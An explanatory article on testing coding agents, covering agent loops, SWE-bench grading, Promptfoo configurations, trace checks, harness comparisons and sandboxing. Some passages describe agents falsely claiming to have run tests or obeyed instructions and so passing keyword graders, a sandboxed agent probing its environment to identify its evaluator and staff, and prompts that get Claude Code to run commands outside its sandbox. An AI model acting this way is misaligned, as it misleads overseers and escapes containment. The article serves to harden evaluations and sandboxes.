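# Evaluating coding agents over many turns: tool use, session history, handoffs and sandboxed runtimes

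## What a coding-agent test consists of

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on the project until it has a result to return. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Researchers and developers compare coding agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a common scoring method. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for coding benchmarks. Each of its tasks has a real bug report or feature request, a copy of the project from before anyone addressed that report or request, and a set of tests to run on the finished code.

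That arrangement covers a single request, but developers usually make several. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a more typical sequence, in which a developer has an agent build a component, extend it, move it to a new framework release, and then make it faster. At each step, the agent may be working on code it wrote earlier. Tests of this longer work have more parts than SWE-bench does, and the parts are easiest to see in a small example.

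### The agent loop

Suppose a firm keeps its invoices in a web application that can export them as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program opens, but the dates in the file come out a day early. (The bug comes from *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), where the cause is a time-zone conversion that runs twice.) A developer asks a coding agent to fix the dates and leave the database migrations alone. Migrations are scripts that change a database's structure, and a wrong one can damage live customer data. Later the developer asks for a second export format, JSON, which other programs can read more easily.

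Between the first message and the agent's reply runs the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for OpenAI's product. The agent harness, meaning the program around the model, puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either text for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or change a file. The model cannot run anything itself. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. For the date bug this might go as follows:

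1. The model outputs a call to search the project for "export". The harness runs the search and appends the name of a file.
2. The model outputs a call to read that file. The harness appends the contents, in which the time-zone conversion appears twice.
3. The model outputs an edit that deletes the second conversion. The harness changes the file and appends a confirmation.
4. The model outputs a call to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and appends the report: they all pass.
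5. The model outputs a sentence for the developer, to the effect that the export now prints the right dates. There is no tool call in it, so the harness displays the sentence and waits.

By now the workspace (the files and running programs that the agent can alter) has changed, and a session history of messages, tool calls and results has built up. When the developer writes again to ask for JSON, Codex includes this history in the new prompt, so the model receives the old instruction about the migrations along with the new request. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text one call can hold. Near that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and the instruction about the migrations may be lost.

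A program can start the same loop without a person at the keyboard by using an agent SDK, a software library for starting and steering an agent harness. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the documentation for one such library, describes a loop that also allows one form of handoff, in which the model passes control to another agent and the loop continues with that agent.

### Tasks, trials and graders

To turn the date bug into a test, someone has to decide what the agent starts with and what counts as success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, names the parts of such a test. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Here the inputs are the invoice project, including the bug, and the developer's message. The criteria are correct dates, an export that otherwise works as before, and untouched migrations. A trial is one attempt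 at the task. Model outputs vary between runs, so the agent may find the duplicate conversion in one trial and add a day to every date in the next, which breaks the dates that were already correct. Evaluators therefore run several trials of the same task.

A grader scores some aspect of a trial. It can be ordinary code, a second model with a written rubric, or a person. For the date bug, one short program could export a known invoice and check its date, and another could compare the migrations folder with the original. A model might judge whether the fix is readable. If a task has several graders, its designer must decide whether a trial has to pass all of them or only reach a combined score threshold.

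Graders can examine the trace, which is the full record of model outputs, tool calls and results in a trial, or the outcome, which is the state of the workspace and connected systems when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, when an agent says that an exported file has the right dates, that message is part of the trace, and the outcome is the dates actually in the file. Developers usually care about the outcome, but it doesn't include everything the agent did. If the agent edits a migration and restores the file before it replies, only the trace contains the edit.

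A coding-agent test involves two harnesses, the agent harness and the evaluation harness. The agent harness is part of what is being tested. According to Anthropic's guide, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its harness working together, so the same model in two harnesses makes two agents, which may well score differently. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model and the basic loop fixed and varies the planning, the tools and the handling of history. The evaluation harness is separate from the agent. It sets up the tasks, runs the agent on them, records the traces, applies the graders and computes the scores. It also gives each trial a clean copy of the workspace, commonly inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach.

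### Two meanings of "turn"

The number of turns in the date fix depends on how a turn is defined. Bolin counts a turn in Codex as everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls, so the fix took one turn. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its own SDK, defines a turn as one round trip inside the loop. By that definition, the fix took five turns: four with tool calls and a last one with only text.

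Both usages appear elsewhere. OpenAI's SDK documentation, like Bolin, counts one run of the loop as one turn of the application. GitHub's *The agent loop*, on the SDK for its Copilot agent, counts each call to the model as a turn. Research papers are split in the same way, and some use both senses. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls its benchmark multi-turn because the user makes a series of requests, but the "Avg. Turns" column in its results counts exchanges between the agent harness and the model.

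Anthropic's SDK has a setting, max_turns, that caps the number of round trips with tool calls. Someone who set it to 2, meaning to allow two user messages, would stop the date fix after the agent had read the file but before it had changed anything.

Using two terms avoids this problem. A user turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does before it replies. A step is one model output or one tool call within a user turn. By these definitions, the date fix has one user turn and nine steps (five outputs and four tool calls), and the request for JSON starts a second user turn. Clicking an "approve" button does not start a new user turn; OpenAI advises developers to treat an approval as a pause in the current run. Zeng and colleagues use "step" differently, to mean a whole engineering request with a time budget of two to four hours.

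A test with only one user turn can still be long and difficult, because the agent may take many steps within that turn. Each SWE-bench task has exactly one user turn. Yet Fan and colleagues class SWE-bench Verified, a later subset screened by human annotators, as a long-horizon benchmark, and their agents work through each task in repeated rounds of reasoning, action and observation. Steps can also far outnumber user turns in sessions with a user. One of the longest sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a second model plays the user, had 27 user messages and over a thousand agent steps.

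### The fail-to-pass format

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from public data on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report problems in "issues", and contributors propose changes in "pull requests". The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They ran the relevant tests before and after each change. They discarded pull requests where no test went from failing to passing or the project would not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks.

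Each task contains the project as it was just before the fix, the text of the issue, and two patches (files that list lines to add and remove). One is the contributor's own solution, called the "gold patch". The other adds the contributor's tests, which the agent does not see. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the gold patch and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and catch damage to features that already worked. For the date bug, a fail-to-pass test would export an invoice dated 1 March and check that the file contains 1 March, while pass-to-pass tests would check the amounts and column order. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

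Wu and colleagues, who call this the dominant executable format in software-engineering evaluation, write it compactly. Let b be the project before the fix, g the gold patch and ĝ the agent's patch. Let b ⊕ ĝ be the project with the agent's patch applied, and let t(s) be 1 if test t passes on project state s and 0 if it fails. Then:

- F, the fail-to-pass set, contains the tests with t(b) = 0 and t(b ⊕ g) = 1.
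- P, the pass-to-pass set, contains the tests with t(b) = 1 and t(b ⊕ g) = 1.
- The agent has resolved the task if t(b ⊕ ĝ) = 1 for every t in F ∪ P.

The benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved. For each task, the evaluation harness restores the old project, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. A test missing from the resulting log counts as a failure.

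The formula gives no partial credit. A patch that corrects the dates but scrambles the amounts scores zero, just like an empty patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which follows the official protocol, counts partial fixes, fixes that break something else and attempts without a valid patch as unsuccessful. However, a patch is judged only by the tests, which SWE-bench takes from the test files that the contributor edited along with the fix. Damage elsewhere in the project can therefore go unnoticed, and some of the tests are faulty.

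For their 2023 baselines, Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files that looked relevant, put those files into the prompt with the issue text, and had the model write a patch. This took one user turn and, in effect, one step, with no agent loop. Later agent harnesses worked through the same tasks step by step, and the format could stay the same because it scores only the final patch.

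### What the format leaves out

Two quite different patches would resolve the date task. One deletes the duplicate conversion from the function that every export shares. The other leaves that function unchanged and corrects the dates in the code that writes CSV files. The tests pass either way. Then the developer asks for JSON. After the first patch, the new format gets correct dates with no further work. After the second, the JSON code calls the shared function and the dates are a day early again, because the agent is building on its own poor decision. A SWE-bench task ends before this can happen, and the next one starts from a clean historical copy of some project. Making tasks longer does not by itself solve this problem. Zeng and colleagues note that some benchmarks now set tasks of up to 20 hours, but each is still a single episode graded once at the end.

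Later requests can also take back earlier ones. Shen and colleagues note that, during a project, users add output formats, correct behaviour, introduce constraints and withdraw requirements. Suppose the developer later decides that all exports should use London time. Some of the tests that the first fix had to pass would then check for the wrong date. The sets F and P come from one historical change, so they don't reflect later requests. A test over several user turns must specify at every turn which requirements still hold.

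The agent must also keep following the instruction about migrations. To handle the JSON request, it might store each customer's preferred format in a new database column, which would need a migration. The developer ruled that out in the first message, perhaps hundreds of steps earlier, and has not repeated it. A single-prompt task has only one user message, so it cannot show whether an agent still follows an instruction from an earlier turn.

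The agent also hears nothing from the user beyond the initial issue, which in SWE-bench averages 195 words. Real requests can give much less detail. In the vaguest version of the date bug that Wu and colleagues give, the user says only that the export "looks off". A sensible agent might reply with a question, but under the standard format that reply would end the loop with the code unchanged, so the fail-to-pass tests would still fail and the task would count as unresolved. The agent's closing message doesn't affect the score either. An agent could tell the developer that it had left the migrations alone when it had rewritten one, and the task would still count as resolved if the tests passed.

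## Testing agent SDKs and their tool use

An evaluation harness tests a bare model by sending it a prompt and grading the text it returns. For a coding agent, the harness uses an agent SDK to start a second program, point it at a directory of code, and limit what the agent may do there. The harness passes the user's message to the SDK, which runs the agent loop to the end of the user turn. The harness then receives the closing message and whatever record of the work the SDK provides.

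### Connecting the two harnesses

Promptfoo, an open-source testing program, can drive several coding agents in this way. Users list the prompts, the systems to test (called "providers") and the checks to apply in a configuration file. Promptfoo's *Evaluate Coding Agents* sorts the providers into tiers. Plain models produce text but cannot open files. Coding-agent SDKs can read and edit code and run commands. They include OpenAI's Codex SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the SDK for OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with many companies' models. The top tier includes the Codex app-server, which OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes as the interface behind products such as the Codex extension for the VS Code editor. OpenAI recommends the Codex SDK for automated jobs, but a tester needs the app-server to examine requests for the user's approval and other messages between Codex and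 these products.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which tests OpenAI's agents as well as those of its competitors. Closing conditions still applied then, but the project's GitHub page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. The code remains open source, so anyone can inspect how it treats Anthropic's agent. The choice of judge deserves more attention, because some checks have a model grade the answer. According to Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex SDK*, Codex can become the default judge if the user has signed in to Codex and no higher-priority credentials are present. In a comparison of Codex with Claude Code, Codex would then grade both its own answers and Claude Code's. Naming another judging model in the configuration avoids this.

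Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, connects to outside agents through a bridge that intercepts their model requests and sends them through Inspect's own model interface. The agent harness keeps its loop and tools, but the evaluator can choose which model answers and gets a record of every model call. A companion package, Inspect SWE, provides Claude Code and Codex ready for such tests. Promptfoo's Codex SDK provider instead uses the events that Codex reports, which include commands and file changes but don't show where one model call ends and the next begins.

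### Default permissions

Default permissions differ between agents. The table combines the Codex SDK defaults with those in Promptfoo's *OpenAI Codex App Server*, *Claude Agent SDK* and *OpenCode SDK*.

| Provider | If the tester names no directory | If the tester names a directory | Permission requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex SDK | Works in the current directory | Can read and write | Follow the SDK's own default |
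| Codex app-server | Works in the current directory | Can only read | Promptfoo declines them |
| Claude Agent SDK | Temporary directory, no tools | Can only read | Need manual approval |
| OpenCode SDK | Temporary directory, no tools | Can only read | Promptfoo denies every tool that the tester has not enabled |

If someone sets the invoice project as the directory and tests all four agents on the date bug without changing anything else, only the agent that runs through the Codex SDK can edit the file. The others can find the duplicate time-zone conversion and describe the fix, but the exported dates stay wrong. Codex would score much higher than Claude Code because of a default in the testing program.

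Defaults also determine how closely the tested agent resembles the one developers use. Promptfoo gives the Claude agent the Claude Code system prompt by default, although the SDK's own default is an empty prompt. Promptfoo doesn't load CLAUDE.md, the file where developers keep a project's standing instructions, unless the tester asks for it. Anthropic advises that an agent should work roughly the same way in a test as in production. If a team's CLAUDE.md includes an instruction not to change database migrations, a test with default settings runs without that instruction.

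### One configuration, setting by setting

The first worked example in Promptfoo's guide is a security audit of two short Python files. One hashes passwords with MD5, which is no longer secure. The other prints customers' card numbers and security codes. The configuration below adapts the example so that Codex, Claude Code and a plain model all attempt the audit.

```yaml
prompts:
  - Audit the Python code in this folder and list every security flaw.

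providers:
  - id: openai:codex-sdk
    config:
      model: gpt-6-luna
      working_dir: ./test-codebase
      sandbox_mode: read-only
      approval_policy: never
      network_access_enabled: false
      output_schema: file://schemas/audit.json

  - id: anthropic:claude-agent-sdk
    config:
      working_dir: ./test-codebase
      custom_allowed_tools: [Read, Grep, Glob]
      permission_mode: dontAsk
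      max_budget_usd: 0.50
      # plus output_format, with the same schema

  - id: openai:gpt-6-luna   # plain model, no files

tests:
  - assert:
      - type: cost
        threshold: 0.25
      # plus a check on the reported vulnerabilities
```

The working directory contains the same two files for both agents. Promptfoo won't start Codex unless the directory is inside a Git repository, which guards against irreversible edits, but the tester can turn this requirement off.

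An audit involves no writing, so the sandbox mode limits Codex to reading. A list of allowed tools does the same for Claude Code, but in the Claude Agent SDK itself, the list only sets which tools the agent may use without asking, and unlisted tools remain available. Promptfoo also treats the list as the complete set of available tools, unless the configuration contains a separate `tools` entry.

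Nobody can answer questions during an automated run, so the approval policy for Codex is "never". Codex then doesn't pause to ask, but the read-only sandbox still applies. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies any permission that the tester has not approved in advance. The Codex sandbox mode covers only files, so network access needs a separate setting. Network access is off by default here, which OpenAI says is also the default for Codex's command-line program.

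The output schema specifies a list of vulnerabilities, each with a file, severity, description and recommendation, followed by an overall risk score and a summary. A short program can then count the findings without interpreting free text. Promptfoo returns Codex's answer as a string and Claude Code's as an object, so the program must accept both or it will fail one agent because of formatting.

The configuration has two kinds of cost limit. `max_budget_usd` stops Claude Code during a run, whereas the `cost` check marks a run as failed after the money has been spent. The Codex provider has no budget cap, and Promptfoo can estimate Codex's cost only when the configuration names a model whose price it knows. Promptfoo estimates that a typical security audit costs 10 to 30 cents and takes 30 to 120 seconds. It also warns that an audit uses about a million tokens (the units in which models process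 text), because Codex loads its standing instructions even for a small codebase.

The plain model is the baseline. It receives the same prompt as the agents but has no access to the files, so Promptfoo expects it to explain how to do a security audit without doing one. If it scored as well as the agents, file access would have made no difference to the result.

This baseline also helps test whether the check works. Promptfoo's example passes any answer that lists at least two vulnerabilities, one of them high or critical, and never compares them with the two planted bugs. A plain model filling in the same schema could invent two serious-sounding flaws and pass. The partial score is the number of findings divided by five, capped at 1, so an agent that reports exactly the two planted bugs gets 0.4, while an agent that pads its list to five gets 1. Elsewhere in the guide, Promptfoo recommends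 asking whether the agent found the intentional bugs, which would be a better check here.

The plain model should have the same output schema as the agents, since otherwise it may fail just because it answered in prose. A second baseline, with both files pasted into the prompt, would show whether the agent loop adds anything once the model can see the code. For two files of a few lines each, the loop may add very little.

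### How spans reach the grader

An agent's closing message contains its own account of the work. To check that account, an evaluation harness needs a record of the individual operations. Promptfoo collects this record as spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a command, with details like the command's text and its exit code, the number with which a program signals success or failure. The format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring tools use. Promptfoo's *Tracing* describes the process, which for an agent runs roughly as follows:

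1. Promptfoo starts a receiver, a small local server that accepts spans, and creates a trace with its own identifier for the test.
2. It passes the identifier along with the request to the agent.
3. As the agent works, the provider or the agent's own software creates spans for commands, file changes and other tool calls, and attaches the identifier.
4. Promptfoo stores the spans with the test they belong to.
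5. When the agent has replied, Promptfoo applies the checks to the stored spans.

Software outside the model writes these records when it carries out a tool call. A model can write "I ran the tests" without running anything, but that sentence doesn't create a span for a command.

How complete the record is depends on the agent. The Claude provider creates a span for each completed tool call, and lists the calls with their arguments and results even when tracing is off. The Codex SDK provider needs a streaming option turned on, and OpenCode needs a plugin that the tester sets up separately. For agents built with OpenAI's more general Agents SDK, Promptfoo warns that no tool or handoff spans arrive without an added exporter.

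Tracing is off by default in Promptfoo, and if the trace receiver fails to start, Promptfoo normally logs the problem and continues without traces. A missing span is therefore poor evidence that the agent skipped something. This matters most when checking for forbidden commands, because an empty record shows none even if the agent ran them. Testers can set Promptfoo to abort when the receiver fails, and can also require at least one span that any working run would produce, such as one for reading a file.

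### What trace assertions can establish

In the invoice task, a tester can use an assertion on the tool to check that the agent called its editing tool, and one on the arguments to check that it edited the export file and not, say, a migration. Some projects write such checks themselves. For example, test code from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's browser, compares tool arguments with patterns that the tester supplies. An assertion on order can show that the agent ran the tests after its edit. With an assertion on count, the tester can require at least one test run or limit the number of commands.

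Tests can check the order of tool calls strictly or loosely. Apple's testing framework lets developers specify which calls must occur in sequence, which may occur at any point, and which tools are forbidden. A separate setting determines whether the agent may make calls that the tester didn't list. With that setting on, a tester can require "edit, then test" and still let the agent read any number of files in between.

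Turn counts are easy to get wrong because Promptfoo's turn markers have the same name for Claude Code and the Codex SDK but different meanings. For Claude Code, a marker stands for one message from the model, including messages from subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). For the Codex SDK, it covers everything up to the agent's reply. With a limit of three markers, Claude Code would fail after three short rounds of work, while Codex could run hundreds of commands within a single marker. A cached answer, which Promptfoo reuses from an earlier run, can leave no turn markers.

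Even an accurate trace shows only that an operation took place. If an agent opens the right file but ignores its contents, the assertion on the tool call's arguments would pass, and the export might still print the wrong date.

### The words "pytest" and "passed"

An example in Promptfoo's guide shows how much a check's result depends on the evidence it uses. The prompt asks Claude Code to replace MD5 with bcrypt, a safer method of hashing passwords, then run the project's tests with pytest and report whether they pass. The check searches the closing message, ignoring case, for "bcrypt", either "pytest" or "test", and either "passed" or "success".

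An agent that never ran the tests could pass by claiming that it had. It could also pass by telling the truth, because the message "I switched to bcrypt but could not run pytest, so I don't know whether the tests passed" contains all the required words. A report that none of the tests passed would contain them too.

Replacing the word search with a judging model wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Another example in the guide uses a model to judge whether the agent created a rate limiter, applied it to the right functions, added tests and updated the project's dependencies. By default, the model receives the agent's closing message, not the finished files. It would handle negated statements better than a word search, but it would still depend on the agent's account of its work.

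Promptfoo acknowledges the limitation and offers a check on the Codex trace that requires at least one command matching `pytest*`. An agent that only mentioned pytest in its message would fail.

The new check can also give wrong results. It accepts `pytest --version`, which prints a version number without running a test, and it probably misses `python -m pytest`, another way to start the tests. A matching command shows only that pytest started. The Codex spans record exit codes and output, so a stricter check could require a successful run after the agent's last edit.

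That would settle whether the agent tested its work, but not whether the new code is correct, since the project's tests may cover too little or the agent may have changed them. To check correctness, the evaluation harness should run its own tests on the finished files, as SWE-bench does. For example, it could confirm that a new user's password produces a bcrypt hash and that the right password still logs the user in.

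### Testing whether the agent requests permission

The Codex app-server can also be used to test approval requests. In Promptfoo's example, the sandbox is read-only and the prompt tells Codex to create an empty file called `approval-check.txt`. If the sandbox blocks the command, Codex should request the permission it needs. Promptfoo takes the user's place and declines. The check then searches the recorded messages between Codex and Promptfoo for a request to run a command and passes if it finds one, regardless of how Codex words its final message.

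A pass shows that the request got through and that Promptfoo answered it automatically, but not that Codex respected the answer. To check that, the tester should also confirm that the file doesn't exist afterwards, as Promptfoo does with `hello.txt` in a separate sandbox example. A pass also doesn't show that Codex would ask on its own, because the prompt tells it to ask. A more demanding test would leave that instruction out.

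The test also needs a counterpart where the agent doesn't need permission. An agent that requests approval before every command would pass Promptfoo's example, but most developers would soon stop reading its requests. Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it built tests for web search in its chat product. Testing only cases where a model should search can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer without searching.

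### Grading the path or the outcome

Evaluators disagree about how much an agent's path, the sequence of actions it took, should count towards its grade. Anthropic favours grading what the agent produced. Its engineers found that tests for a fixed sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer hadn't thought of. In the invoice task, a designer may expect the agent to search for "export", read the file, edit it and run the tests. But one agent might guess the file's name from the project's layout and skip the search, and another might read the file with a shell command instead of the dedicated reading tool. Both could fix the dates but still fail a test that requires the expected tool calls.

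Anthropic's example of an unforeseen solution comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers under a company's rules. On a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The evaluation recorded a failure, though in Anthropic's view the customer got a better solution. The example illustrates a risk of checking an agent's path, but checking outcomes carries the same risk. A grader that accepts only one final booking, chosen in advance, will reject a better one, just as a grader that requires a fixed sequence of steps would. The verdict may also have been right, since an airline may prefer an agent that applies its policy as intended.

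Outcome checks have the opposite weakness, because they accept any route to the right result. They would miss an agent reading a file of passwords while it looks for the date bug, since the final code is the same either way. Pydantic, which makes a rival testing library, adds that software can get worse between versions without any change in its answers. An agent might start reading 30 files instead of three, and a test of the final code would miss the increase.

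The right check usually depends on whether the requirement describes a result or the agent's conduct. A program can check a result, such as "The export prints the correct date", on the finished project. Only the trace can show whether the agent followed an instruction about its conduct, such as "Ask before you touch the database". Promptfoo likewise recommends trace checks when the requirement is that the agent ran tests, requested approval or used a particular tool.

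Prohibitions cause less trouble than required sequences. A designer can't list every good way to fix a date, but if the user has ruled out changes to migrations, no acceptable solution includes one. A check for migration edits will therefore reject far fewer valid fixes than a rule such as "search before you read".

How to grade an agent that skips verification is less clear. If the user asked it to run the tests, the grade should reflect that it disobeyed. If the user didn't ask, a correct fix is still correct without a test run. Careless agents should fail more often over many trials anyway, and good outcome tests will detect that without a path check. This argument is weaker when the outcome tests cover little of what might break. A record that the agent ran the project's full test suite is then useful evidence about the parts those tests miss.

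Anthropic still allows path checks. Its sample evaluation for a login vulnerability combines tests of the code with a list of required tool calls: read a file in the authentication folder, edit a file, and run the tests. Anthropic presents the list as an illustration of what is possible, but says that in practice coding evaluations mostly rely on unit tests and a model's assessment of code quality, with other graders added only as needed. That seems a sensible default for a single request, provided the tester also checks that the agent obeyed any explicit prohibition.

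### One model in several harnesses

All these checks apply to the model and its agent harness together. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness contributes by running seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 real GitHub issues in eight groups of programming languages. OpenClaw, one of the seven, is a general assistant that can also use productivity tools and browse the web. The researchers wanted to know how well such assistants handle software engineering.

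Every harness had the same task prompt, the same copy of the project and an hour per task, with no network access except to the model. The team left each harness's system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule unchanged because it was comparing these. After each trial, the evaluation harness took the patch from the repository, ignoring the agent's closing message, and ran the usual SWE-bench tests.

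The table gives the results for five of the harnesses with two of the models. Costs are totals for all 350 tasks.

| Agent harness | GLM 5.1: resolved | GLM 5.1: cost | Qwen 3.6-flash: resolved | Qwen 3.6-flash: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | $389 | 62.8% | $104 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | $338 | 60.9% | $87 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | $391 | 58.3% | $69 |
| nanobot | 68.7% | $525 | 52.5% | $175 |
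| GenericAgent | 62.9% | $86 | 38.5% | $39 |

Switching from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent raises the score by about 10 percentage points with GLM 5.1 and by 24 with Qwen 3.6-flash. The five harnesses rank in the same order with both models, which suggests that some really are better at this work. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are only about seven tasks apart with each model, so their order means less than the gap between either of them and GenericAgent.

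The choice of harness can also hide the difference between the models. GLM 5.1 beats Qwen 3.6-flash in every row, but its score in GenericAgent (62.9%) is almost the same as Qwen 3.6-flash's in Hermes Agent (62.8%). Anyone who saw only those two scores, without the harnesses, would think the models were equally good.

A higher cost didn't guarantee a higher score. With GLM 5.1, nanobot was the most expensive of the five and came fourth. GenericAgent cost about a sixth as much, and its resolve rate was six percentage points lower.

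The connection between the evaluation harness and the agent can matter more than any of this. Zheng and colleagues compared a bare adapter, the code that links an agent harness to the benchmark, with their full version, both using GLM 5.1. The bare adapter scored 19.3% and the full one 71.2%. With the bare adapter, the SWE-bench evaluator could not apply 69.1% of the submitted patches to the project, but around 62% of the patches it could apply resolved their task. With the full version, less than 1.5% of patches failed to apply. Most of the missing score therefore came from faulty patch delivery, though a reader who saw only the final score would have blamed the agent.

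Anthropic reports a similar jump, though its cause is less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the evaluation, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With corrections and a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%. Because Anthropic changed the grading and the harness together, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

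### A common harness or each agent's own

With differences this large, it matters whether a comparison runs every model in the same harness or each model in its developer's own. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks on the command line, has a common harness called Terminus-2, which gives every model the same simple tool, a terminal. Because the tools and instructions are identical, any difference in score must come from the models or from chance. A common harness also makes it easier to compare new models with old ones, because commercial agents change between releases.

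Identical conditions can still favour one model. A company may have trained its model with its own agent's editing tools, and the model loses that advantage when it has only a plain terminal. The choice of harness also affects the results. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 leads Qwen 3.6-flash by 10 points in Hermes Agent and by 24 in GenericAgent. Both comparisons are fair, since the two models share a harness, but the size of the lead depends on which harness they share. Testing in a single harness therefore measures how well each model works in that harness, which may not be how well it works in others.

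A team choosing between Codex and Claude Code should test each model in its own harness, with the permissions and standing instructions it would have in daily work, because the team will use the whole product. This test doesn't show why one agent did better. If Codex comes out ahead, its model may be stronger, or its harness may give the model better-chosen context.

Evaluators therefore need at least one common harness, and preferably more, to compare models, and each agent's own harness to compare products. To make both comparisons, a tester could, for instance, use Promptfoo to run an OpenAI model in Codex and OpenCode, and an Anthropic model in Claude Code and OpenCode. If the OpenAI model did better in OpenCode but Codex and Claude Code tied, Claude Code's harness would be the likely reason.

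Crossing harnesses with models doubles the number of runs, but using fewer tasks can reduce the cost. Zheng and colleagues selected 80 of their 350 tasks for a "Lite" version that costs about a quarter as much to run. Its scores differ from the full benchmark's by an average of 0.81 percentage points. They chose the 80 tasks using results from the same combinations of harness and model, so the difference may be larger for new combinations.

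Each task in Claw-SWE-Bench is a single request, which limits what the study can show about long sessions. One of Hermes Agent's main features is a persistent memory that carries facts, preferences and past procedures from one session to the next, but this memory is of little use when each task is a separate GitHub issue. The ranking of harnesses could change if the user came back with more requests.

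## Sandboxed runtimes: isolation, resetting and network access

An agent that can run shell commands can affect much more than the code it was asked to fix. A careless delete command could wipe the tester's own documents, and a test of an export feature could email a real customer. Evaluators therefore run an agent's commands in a sandbox. The word covers everything from a few restrictions on one program to a separate virtual computer, so readers can't tell how isolated the agent was unless the evaluator says what the sandbox restricted.

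The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which created the Inspect framework, has a scheme for describing this. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an announcement from August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. The host axis covers how well the sandbox keeps the agent from taking over or damaging the machine underneath. The network axis covers which outside systems the agent can contact, including the internet. For the date-export task, an evaluator might choose these settings:

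| Axis | Example setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | File reading, editing and a shell, but no web search or email tool | Mailing a customer through a ready-made tool |
| Host | Commands run in a container with a copy of the invoice project and none of the tester's own folders | Deleting the tester's files by mistake |
| Network | No connections from the container | Sending invoice data to an outside server |

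Each axis needs its own setting. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Inspect, warns that switching off a container's network does not affect tools such as web search, because they run outside the container. An evaluator who relied on the network setting alone might think the agent was offline while it was reading search results.

### Where the agent loop runs

Inspect keeps the agent loop outside the sandbox. When the model outputs a call to run the invoice project's tests, four things happen:

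1. The Inspect process, on the tester's machine, receives the tool call.
2. The tool's code, which is part of that process, asks the sandbox to execute the test command.
3. The command runs inside the container and returns its output.
4. Inspect records the output and sends it to the model with the rest of the history.

Only the third step takes place in the container. The code of tools and graders runs outside it, even when a task has a sandbox. A custom tool that opens files directly, instead of through Inspect's sandbox interface, will therefore open files on the tester's own computer.

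The container never contacts the model, so it needs no API key and its network can stay off. The agent's commands also can't reach the log. One remaining weakness is the container's output, which AISI says future agents might use to attack Inspect's own code. AISI says it is working on defences.

This design also helps separate the agent's errors from infrastructure faults. If a command times out or lacks permission, Inspect reports the error to the model, which can try something else. If the connection to a remote container drops, Inspect ends the trial with an error. Lost output is harder to notice, because when a command prints more than 10 MB, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end and raise no error. A grader that reads a very long test log this way could miss the first results, so AISI advises writing such output to a file.

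Claude Code and Codex are complete programs that a tester can install in the container. The program then needs a connection to the model and usually an API key, which the agent's commands may be able to read. To keep the real key away from the agent, the program can send its requests with a dummy key to a proxy outside the sandbox, which replaces it with the real one.

A sandbox's connection to the model can still reveal more than the evaluator expects. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI placed OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, in a sandbox that could reach only internal proxies for language models. AISI asked the agent to find out what it could about its deployment. The agent worked out AISI's name and the full name of an employee. A single request to the model interface returned the names of over a thousand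 fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. A safer proxy would accept requests to one named model and refuse requests to list the others.

Logging is also harder with this arrangement. A program inside the container normally keeps its logs there, where the agent's commands could change them. The proxy keeps a safe record of the model requests but not of what each command did to the workspace, so an evaluator who wants both has to export the command records during the run.

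Anthropic has run the agent loop both inside and outside the sandbox in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and any fault during startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, which it says reduced security only slightly because the virtual machine still controls files and network access. One advantage of the first version was that no program outside the sandbox could grant an exception. Claude Code has such a program, and a misleading prompt or a tired user can get it to run a command without the sandbox. In an automated test, an evaluator can keep the loop outside and avoid that problem by giving the harness no way to grant exceptions.

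### From process restrictions to virtual machines

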